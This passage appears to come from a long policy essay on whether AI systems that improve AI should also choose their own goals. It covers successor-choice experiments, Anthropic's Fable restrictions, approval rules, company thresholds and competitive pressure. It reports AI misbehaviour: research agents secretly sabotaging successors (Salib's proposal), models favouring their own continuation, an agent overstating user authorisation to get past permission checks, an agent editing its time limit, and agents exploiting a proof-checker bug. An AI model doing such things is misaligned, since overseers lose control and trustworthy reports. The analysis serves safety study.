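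An AI might pass on a goal without being able to find it. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which value preferences passed from teacher to student in this way. An AI could therefore train a successor on its own answers to try to pass on its goals. But making the successor more capable than its teacher takes further training, which might not preserve the inherited goals. The same experiments found that models with similar preferences can respond differently to the same intervention.

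AI systems are also getting better at alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic described using AI agents to reduce known faults in other models. It said this problem is convenient to automate because public benchmarks exist for faults such as deception. An AI trying to preserve its own goal would have to write its own benchmark, which requires knowing what the goal is.

### Rivals and careless agents

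Competition lowers the value of staying the same. If a rival is about to improve and take most of what the agent wants, V₀ might fall from 0.8 to 0.3, which would lower the threshold in the second row from 0.89 to 0.33. The prospect of being retired has a similar effect. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and he counts this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress. But a model that expects to be retired in a few months also has little to lose by gambling on a successor.

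Salib thinks AIs could avoid an arms race more easily than people can. They might show one another their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do, and only a small group would be able to improve themselves at first. That group is probably no longer small, since several companies now run thousands of copies of comparable models. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate, but they did so to break the rules, which is not encouraging for collective restraint.

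Some agents may not care whether a successor shares their goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals and examines cases where it fails. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of the change and judges the future by its present goals. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have by then could swap a hard goal for an easy one and count this as success. Whether a successor would share its present goals would not affect such an agent's decision to improve itself.

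Other agents will care but misjudge the odds. When many agents face the same choice, the one that most overestimates p is the most likely to go ahead, and its mistake affects everyone else. Restraint by most agents is therefore not enough if each of them can build a successor.

### What models choose for their successors

Experiments have begun to test whether models would protect their goals when shaping a successor. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions of each model learned that "I" refers to its weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

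Hao and Ho then told each model that it had developed a much more capable successor for its operator and would be retired when the successor went into use. The model could make the successor a continuation of itself, an independent system that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or an independent system that followed the operator.

| What the model had learned that it is | Own continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
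|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The jump occurs when the model identifies with something a successor could inherit. A new system can have the old goal, but it can't be the same running process. In a related test, models that identified with their goal were, like Salib's imagined agent, more accepting of replacement if the goal survived. They approved of being shut down and replaced by an identical system 95 per cent of the time, and by an unrelated one 52 per cent of the time.

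The untrained models' reassuring 96 per cent depended on the options they were given. In another scenario, Hao and Ho asked them to choose between a successor with their own preferences and one with different preferences, with no option to defer to the operator. They chose the successor with their own preferences 98 per cent of the time.

The models stated choices in imagined situations and did not try to train anything. They also chose from options that Hao and Ho had offered them, so picking "continuation" is very different from defying an order. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how writing about AI shapes models' behaviour, suggests another reason for caution. It quotes a passage from the scenario *AI 2027* in which a system called Agent-4 has to work out how to align Agent-5 to itself, and pairs it with a test question about the same choice. A model trained on such stories may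 give the answer those stories suggest.

The larger gap for Salib's argument is that nobody offered the models the chance to refuse. The successor already existed and was certain to have whatever the model selected, so p was effectively 1. To test the argument, researchers would have to let a model decline to build a successor and vary the chance that the model's goals would be lost.

AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes a more playful exercise, involving real training, in which the organisers asked several models, including GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus, to fine-tune an open model to lead their group. They started with a model too small to navigate their shared environment, until the organisers suggested the most capable one available. Their first choice hardly suggests an urge to build powerful successors, but it may only show bad planning.

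### Improvement on assignment

An agent told to do AI research needs no motive of its own for improving AI. It can make training faster because that is its assignment, just as it would fix a web page. Salib excludes such cases from his argument. In a note, he accepts that people might improve AI using tool-like systems that have no awareness of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger. Today's research agents are less narrow than the tools he had in mind, but they also work on improvements that people have requested.

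Salib's argument still matters for these agents if some of them have lasting goals, because an agent that objects to being surpassed may be assigned to build the system that will surpass it. He suggests that AIs in this position could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead to dead ends. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. For a laboratory, it would mean that its research agents were secretly working against it. If such an agent found a way to pass on its goals, it would instead have reason to work hard on the successor while shaping it to serve those goals.

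## Restricting agents' work on AI development

A research agent's tendency to sabotage or shape its successor matters much less if the agent can't do AI development work. A laboratory can restrict an agent by limiting what the model will help with, withholding the computing power and training systems that experiments need, or requiring a person to approve changes. The most public attempt so far limited what the model would help with, and it went badly at first.

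### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the attacks in UK AISI's July test, but has extra safeguards. Most of these concerned cybersecurity and biology, but one concerned AI development. Anthropic announced it on page 13 of a 319-page system card. Willison (2026) preserves the original wording in *4 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*. Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Its examples were pretraining pipelines, which prepare text and feed it to a model in the first, predictive stage of training; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run over many chips; and chip design.

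When a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, users saw a notice and got their answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a request involved AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well and without a notice. Anthropic named three ways to lower the quality of these answers.

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs, which push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
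- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The burden on those organisations could still be large. The safeguards would affect 3 per cent of their requests if they sent 1 per cent of all traffic, and 30 per cent if they sent 0.1 per cent.

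Researchers objected within hours, mostly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out that a developer given bad advice could no longer tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a worry that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

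Other critics doubted the motive. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

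Another objection is specific to safety. Salib imagined research agents that secretly do poor work to hold back a successor, and safety researchers test models for this kind of sabotage. Anthropic had proposed deliberately making a model behave very similarly toward selected users.

Anthropic changed the policy the next day after criticism. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that programs calling the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for gaps, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower, with few false alarms, and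 ready sooner. Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised.

Users who can see when a request is blocked can reword it until it gets through, so giving them a mediocre answer instead does make the restriction harder to evade. But it also hides the restriction from honest users, who are presumably most of the people affected by mistakes.

### Howard's rule

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, as revised on 11 June, explains that the company fears speeding up other developers whose systems would pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company says it is uncertain how severe this danger is. Its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and it argues that automatic enforcement avoids helping those most willing to break the terms. A spokesperson also cited national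 security, telling Fortune magazine that the United States and its allies lead in AI chips and the software that runs them, and that Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips.

Safety and commercial interest both favor this restriction, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic labeled the first version "competitive use safeguards" in a system card heading, which weakens any claim that its motive was only safety. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz accepts that the motive may be partly competitive and still considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but he calls the original hidden version a serious mistake.

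Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, thought the restriction was backwards. He proposed that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work but let all other developers use it, so that the frontier would stand still "by definition". Anthropic had done the reverse, which he thought would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he thinks a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start with itself.

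The phrase "by definition" is too strong. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and a rival's scores 95. The rival uses the leader's model to build one that scores 103, which advances the frontier. The rival now has to stop using its own model for AI development, but the old leader may use that model to build one that scores 106. Howard's rule would prevent a company from repeatedly using its best model to extend its own lead, but progress could continue as the lead changes hands.

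Anthropic's policy does nothing directly to slow frontier AI development, because the company still uses its best models for its own research. In a November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human intervention. Adding a new type of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Brown also expects Claude to discover, entirely by itself, how to train equally good models with less computing power.

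The best reply to Howard is that if the leader in AI development stops alone, a less careful rival will take the lead, which is why some people propose a coordinated pause instead. The strength of this reply depends on whether the leader is more careful than its rivals.

The main limitation of Anthropic's rule, for separating goals from capability improvement, is that it sorts users by employer. The same weights are used for AI development inside the company, while outside requests for such work are sent to a weaker model. The rule applies regardless of whether the system doing the work has a lasting goal. It could still help with the second half of the separation, restricting agents' work on AI development, because it is enforced by a classifier, a separate program that examines everything Fable reads, including files and search results as well as the user's message. If a Fable agent deployed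 to run a warehouse began working on training infrastructure unasked, the classifier might catch it without the agent's cooperation.

### What the restriction covers now

The restriction is still in force. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5.2 and its predecessors, gives a slightly different list of examples: distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and kernel development for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular chip. The list no longer includes pretraining pipelines, though they may still be restricted. The new kernel item fits the national-security reason better than the fear of a general speed-up, because a faster kernel speeds up AI on any chip, and a rule meant to prevent that would cover standard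 chips too.

Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5, and the conversation stays there until the user switches back. For developers who call the model from their own programs, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* defines the category as help with "the development of competing AI models" and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it too. Developers pay for these refusals even when Fable has written nothing. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and reports few false alarms in this category. Organisations with a good reason can apply for looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement does not list AI researchers among those who may apply.

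How much the fallback restricts anyone depends on how capable the weaker model is. In June, Anthropic repeated its test of how much Claude can speed up training a small language model, this time on identical processors.

| Model | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the original fallback | 32.6 times |

A user sent to Opus 4.8 therefore still had a very capable assistant for this work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up optimisation and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A user might have recovered much of the difference by telling it to keep going. This kind of fallback slows capability work but would not stop a determined laboratory.

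### Five requests

Any rule about what a model may help with needs a boundary, and that boundary is hard to place even for ordinary requests. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Request | Is it capability work? | What would blocking it cost safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a data loader, the program that feeds examples to a model in training | Only if the model is. The same bug can stall a frontier training run or a student's spam filter. | A great deal. Nearly every experiment that trains a model needs one. |
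| Speed up a chip kernel | Yes. Every model that uses the operation runs faster. | Something. Experiments would cost more, mainly for groups with little money. |
| Design a pretraining run | Yes, if the run is large. | Little for most projects, but a lot for those that need a new kind of model. |
| Write an evaluation | It depends on who uses it. A programming test can warn of a dangerous ability or serve as a training target. | A great deal. Researchers could no longer use the model to build tests for deception or sabotage. |
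| Study how a small model learns | Often. A finding about which data work best may hold for large models too. | A great deal. Few people outside the big companies can afford to train anything larger. |

Anthropic's examples come closest to the second and third requests. Those are a sensible place to start because blocking them does the least harm to safety research, though it still does some. A filter that blocked all pretraining work would hinder Bengio's Scientist AI, which needs a predictor trained from scratch. Futurism reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained in June that Fable's filters were already catching its work on running models on graphics processors.

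The fourth request is probably the most underrated. Agents have made their fastest progress where a program can score each attempt, as with AIDE2, so a good automatic test may improve capability more than a faster kernel would. A careful laboratory also needs such tests to find faults. The fifth request can likewise serve both purposes, since Anthropic uses kernel optimisation and the training of a small model to measure how well Claude does AI research. On the kernel test, Mythos 5 reached a speed-up of 431 times, and Anthropic equates a speed-up of 300 times with 40 hours of human effort.

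A classifier has access to a request and its context, but usually not to its purpose. Someone planning a large pretraining run can ask for a data loader, a test and a study of a small model in separate conversations, and each request looks harmless. What counts as frontier work also changes over time. Ready, for example, trains his own models to rank search results for a small travel business, and he fine-tunes a type of image model that was a frontier research project five years earlier. A definition of AI development broad enough to last would soon cover much of the software industry.

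Rare targets also make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose that 300 of every million requests really concern frontier development and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of them. If it wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other requests, it flags

270 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake

so nearly four out of five people it stops have done nothing wrong. To get the mistakes below half, it must wrongly flag fewer than about 270 requests in a million. Anthropic's classifier may well manage this, but a broader definition would make it harder.

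A developer could instead try to remove the ability by keeping AI research out of a model's training. That would be safer than a filter, since rewording a request cannot supply knowledge the model never had. But the skills in the table are mostly ordinary programming and statistics. A general model without them would be a much worse product, and a model with them could learn the rest from a textbook.

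### Computing power and training systems

Limiting an agent's resources doesn't require anyone to judge what a request is for. Even an agent that knows exactly how to train a better successor can't do so without chips.

Resource limits also separate large projects from small ones more sharply than a classifier does. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. With a chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, two runs would need

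1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens: about 83 chip-hours
100 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens: about 830,000 chip-hours

A cap of 1,000 chip-hours allows a dozen of the small runs but only about a thousandth of the large one. It would hardly affect an academic studying how small models learn, but it would prevent an agent from training a large successor.

An agent under the cap can still make discoveries. In the example of the programming model, the team learned from two small runs that cleaner data helps, then used the finding at full size. A capped agent could do the same small runs and pass the recipe to someone with more chips. Resource limits therefore suit the warehouse agent much better than the research agent. The warehouse agent needs no training systems, so its owner can withhold them completely, but a research agent needs some, and its owner has to decide how much to allow.

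Limits also have to be set where the agent can't change them, unlike the time limit that the AI Scientist edited. A developer would do better to enforce the compute budget from a separate system whose credentials the agent never holds. Even then, an agent with a company bank account could rent chips elsewhere. And if the developer kept the agent's own weights secret from it, the agent could still fine-tune an open model.

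### Requiring a person's approval

Many software teams already have approval rules, which let an agent prepare the work and leave the last step to a person. Anthropic describes a user asking Claude to merge code into a shared project that required two approvals for changes written by an agent but only one for those written by a person. Claude had earlier saved a note to always record the user as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one approval. It followed the note, and a permission check blocked it. Claude then left that step to the user.

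The approval rule relied on a label that the agent could write. The permission check worked because it limited what the agent could do, regardless of the label. An approval rule for AI development also needs a permission check to enforce it. If the agent holds the credentials to start a training run, it can start one without asking, even if its instructions require approval.

Later models still do this occasionally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, which fits the explanation from zeal. The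 rate is low, but it could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs.

People also have to decide which steps need their approval. A researcher who must approve every experiment soon has only minutes for each, while approving a whole year's programme means approving many changes that nobody has yet imagined. It seems more practical to require approval only for a few large steps that are hard to undo, such as starting a full-size training run, changing the measure of success, or giving a new model access to the research systems.

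### When company thresholds apply

The three leading American developers have policies that impose extra requirements once AI becomes good enough at AI research. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | What triggers the threshold | What follows |
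|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
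| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Stronger security still, and a review of the safety case |
| Anthropic | AI can replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | A public assessment of whether safeguards keep the risk low |

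A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews of safety cases from external releases to large-scale internal use. This matters here because most work to improve capabilities happens before release.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggers differ in how much acceleration they require and in what they measure. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be met when a generation took 10 weeks, and OpenAI's higher threshold when it took four. OpenAI's lower threshold is based on how much a model helps individual researchers. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, explains that making each researcher about four times as productive does not double the pace of progress, because research has diminishing returns. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's lower threshold long before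 the field as a whole moved twice as fast.

There has been a public dispute over Anthropic's threshold. In June, the company decided that Mythos 5 had not reached it. Its tests could no longer determine this, because the model beat the level set for top human performance on all but one, so Anthropic relied on two other findings. Its staff did not think Mythos 5 was close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers, and the model's capabilities were no further above the long-run trend than the previous model's had been. METR, which tested an early version, thought the model probably could not reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said its tests could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

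Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly, because METR had just estimated that the acceleration inside Anthropic was close to the threshold. METR's estimate is too close to the threshold, and its range too wide, to show whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic may be right, but it both wrote the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it. A policy meant as a warning would do better to treat a plausible crossing as a crossing, since waiting for proof is riskiest when progress is fastest.

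These thresholds measure skill and speed, not who chooses the research objectives or whether the system has a lasting goal. A set of bounded services that doubled the pace of progress would trigger Anthropic's threshold, but an agent with a lasting goal and mediocre research skills would not. The policies could therefore support separating goal selection from capability improvement by showing when it becomes urgent, though a company could comply with all of them without separating the two.

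### The Beijing red line and the law

A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed a stricter rule in March 2024. Their statement, from a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, sets out red lines for AI development. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent could not get around it by building a successor instead of improving itself.

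The wording concerns what a system is able to do, which suggests withholding credentials and computing power, not only instructing the system to ask first. It also requires people to assist as well as approve. On a natural reading, a laboratory would violate it if its agents could build the next model alone after a director had approved. But the statement does not define assistance, and a company could argue that supplying the chips and writing the objective is enough. The statement also does not specify how much one approval may cover.

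The red line has no legal force, and the two most relevant laws are considerably weaker. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. A voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for companies to consider whether a model can improve itself or automate AI research. But the Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, and it is debatable how far this exempts a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to build the next one.

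California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals with that situation more directly. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Neither law forbids AI systems from improving AI or requires a person to approve each round of improvement. A company could probably comply with both while its agents trained a successor overnight, if it had assessed the risk and followed its published safeguards.

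## Commercial and competitive pressure to combine the two

Existing laws and company policies let developers decide how much goal selection to hand to the systems that improve AI. A developer that could have people choose the goals may still have business reasons not to, the most direct being that people are slow.

### What it costs to wait for people

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days. People spend 10 of them choosing the question, judging the results and deciding what to adopt, and the other 90 go on work that AI can do. If AI does that work 20 times as fast, it takes 4.5 days and the whole cycle takes 14.5. More generally, if people account for a share h of the original cycle and AI speeds up the rest s times, the cycle speeds up by a factor of

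1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

With h = 0.1 and s = 20, this is 6.9. The share of the cycle taken up by people rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent.

| Speed-up of AI's part (s) | Speed-up of the whole cycle | People's share of the new cycle | Further speed-up from leaving people out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 18% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 3.6 | 36% | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 6.9 | 69% | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 10.9 times |

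The last column assumes that AI would take over people's decisions and make them s times as fast too. While AI is only twice as fast as people, a laboratory gives up very little by waiting for them. When AI is 100 times as fast, the laboratory could go almost 11 times faster without them. A laboratory's willingness to wait today is therefore weak evidence that it will wait later.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the same reasoning to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. Gwern concludes that it may be worth replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other ways. Going by the table, at s = 20 a system that makes its own decisions completes 2.9 cycles for every one that includes people, so it produces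 more value overall even if each of its cycles is worth only 35 per cent as much. At s = 100, about 9 per cent is enough.

That comparison leaves out the computing required. Running 2.9 times as many cycles takes 2.9 times as many chip-hours, and a laboratory that is short of chips can use them on other projects while people deliberate. Waiting does the most harm when each cycle builds on the last, as in recursive self-improvement.

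Waiting also does little harm in absolute terms. If people took 20 days over their decisions instead of 10, the cycle would still run about 4.1 times as fast as it did before AI. The laboratory would be at a disadvantage only against a rival that decided faster.

### Drexler on competition

Drexler expects less pressure than this, partly because he thinks people can guide research from outside the loop. In the example, suppose that 8 of the 10 days of decision-making can overlap with further experiments. The cycle then takes 6.5 days and goes about 15 times as fast, which recovers most of the loss. However, 8 days of deliberation is longer than a cycle, so at least one more cycle will have followed the old direction by the time people can change it.

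Drexler also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. He accepts that competition will push them to hand over tactical ones, such as when to fire a defensive missile or place a trade, because whoever responds slowly loses. A strategy guides action over a long period, so its quality matters more than the speed of choosing it. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan and revise, yet it provides for an immediate response. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. Even someone in a hurry could scan the list and make "a quick, gut choice".

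This argument is a good one for decisions whose timing depends on the outside world, but in AI research the timing depends on the research itself. If research ran 20 times faster, a laboratory that reviews its objectives every three months would do three months' work in under five days. Its strategic decisions would then come up about as often as its tactical ones used to. It could keep each objective for longer, but it would then pursue some of them after the results had made them pointless.

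The list of options also gives less control than it seems to. A person who chooses by gut from a list an AI wrote is in much the same position as the manager who always accepts a tool's recommendation. Drexler himself warns that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be those that give appealing rather than good advice.

He expects senior people to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them. That seems right for chief executives, who rarely give up their role by choice. Researchers who choose sub-problems and measures are less secure, because their managers can take those decisions away to meet a deadline.

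### Customers who want results

Gwern's other economic argument is that customers want results more than advice. A driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it, and an investor would rather have the profit than the tip. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, likewise argues that laboratories train their models to act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense.

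Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who were not grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Similarly, Gwern describes how the American military struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its growing number of drones, and how heavy workloads were turning oversight into a formality.

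These examples show convincingly that people will give up the choice of actions, but in each case people kept control of the goal. The chess programs kept the objective they were given, and a trading program can place orders in microseconds while its owners limit what it may buy. Customer demand is therefore strong evidence that companies will build agents, but much weaker evidence that they will let agents choose objectives.

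Customers may still come to want agents with open-ended goals, because writing good assignments takes work. A shopkeeper may start by asking an agent to run one advertising campaign, then ask it to handle advertising, and finally ask it to keep the shop profitable. Each step saves the shopkeeper effort. The last one gives the agent a goal with no end point, although the shopkeeper still chose it.

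If a laboratory sells one general model for every use, the model that runs a shop also has the skills to improve AI. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026), Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, cites the cost of training as a reason for companies like hers to go public. A company facing such costs has a strong reason to spread them over as many buyers as it can. Filtering some requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, is far cheaper than training a second model that lacks the skills to improve AI.

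### What faster AI research is worth

The financial case for using AI to improve AI is very strong. Tom Brown of Anthropic expects Claude to produce cheaper training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If a quarter of that goes on training, a method that cuts the computing needed by a tenth would save $20 billion.

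Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate how much such methods contribute to progress. They multiply three yearly growth rates over the past decade:

1.5 (better hardware) × 2.5 (more spending) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11

Better algorithms are the largest factor. At the current rate of improvement, a laboratory whose algorithms are three months behind a rival's needs about 32 per cent more computing to get the same result. If the laboratory fell behind because it waited for people, it can make up the gap only by spending about a third more on computing.

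Company plans reflect these incentives. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic set out its plans in its S-1, which American companies file before selling shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. By his count, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company's market value was $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, and that it now faces pressure from shareholders for profits.

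None of this requires AI to choose the objectives. Cheaper training is one of the easiest goals to set as a bounded task, because a program can measure the computing saved. But a company that has told shareholders it must automate the whole development cycle or lose to competitors will find it hard to explain why it keeps a slow human step that a rival has removed.

### What AI researchers expect

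Interviews from before most of these plans became public show that people in the field already expected this pressure. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, and most of the rest were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

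Seventeen participants described a similar path. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people kept the overall direction, and finally run whole research cycles. A professor predicted that people would by then be the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". A researcher at one of the companies expected human time to stop limiting progress once models could reliably judge their own answers. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. If they are right, choosing objectives will be the last step people hand over, and it will also be the one that slows the rest of the work.

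Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. Participants in 12 interviews said that a release would help competitors, and those in ten mentioned the shortage of computing. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, a value that an ordinary customer would find hard to match. A start-up founder, however, argued that laboratories can't afford to hold models back when they "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

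Companies have since done some of both, selling very capable models while restricting outsiders' use of them for frontier AI work. The interviews are better evidence of how insiders reason than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

### The pull towards autonomy

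Genewein and colleagues argue that human feedback is slow and expensive, both when training a model and when supervising it, and that this pushes developers towards systems that need less of it. A system that receives fewer corrections has to rely more on its own objectives. They think this raises the risk that it will pursue instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, in ways nobody intended.

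They accept that very capable AI does not have to be an agent, and they discuss question-answering systems, Scientist AI and training for short-term rewards as alternatives. They still expect the systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents, because of the economic pressure to reduce human oversight. Their forecast deserves some weight because they work at one of the companies under that pressure, but it is a judgement, and they do not measure how strong the pressure is.

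The number of AI agents adds to the pressure to combine goal selection with capability improvement. Training a human researcher takes years, while a company with enough chips can start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours, so agents can easily outnumber the people available to direct them.

The most worrying pressure in the report comes from what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A system that improves itself needs a constant supply of tests it has not yet mastered, or progress may stall. People can't write tests fast enough, and they will struggle even more once AI surpasses them. Genewein and colleagues suggest automating test creation, or giving systems open-ended goals toward which people can measure progress, such as advancing science in general.

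Either remedy would weaken the separation. A laboratory that automates its tests hands over goal selection of the fourth degree. One that asks its systems to advance science gives them the kind of goal that the separation is supposed to keep from them. A laboratory might do either without wanting to remove people from the process, because its old tests were no longer informative. People could keep some control by writing the rules for what makes a good test and checking a sample, but they would be judging tests of abilities they don't have.

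The difficulty of evaluating results can also slow the move to combine goal selection with capability improvement. In one case the report describes, a group of agents was working on mathematical conjectures when one found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick. A laboratory that accepts such results wastes its own money, so it has a commercial reason to keep someone checking them.

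### Liability, failures and buyers

Legal liability can make that reason stronger. Suppose that removing an approval step saves a company $20 million a year and adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious failure. The company should keep the step if a failure would cost it more than

$20 million ÷ 0.01 = $2 billion

If courts would make the company pay for only a tenth of the harm, the harm has to exceed $20 billion before the company gains by keeping the step. Liability therefore works best when companies expect to pay for most of the damage they do. It works badly for disasters so large that the company could not pay or that no courts would remain to hear the case.

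Companies do sometimes bear the losses from their own failures. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software. Gwern argues that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in its trading loop, which makes it hard to step in when a program goes wrong. Each firm has a reason to fear the next failure, but learning from accidents has limits because a firm that slows down to prevent one loses trades every day in the meantime.

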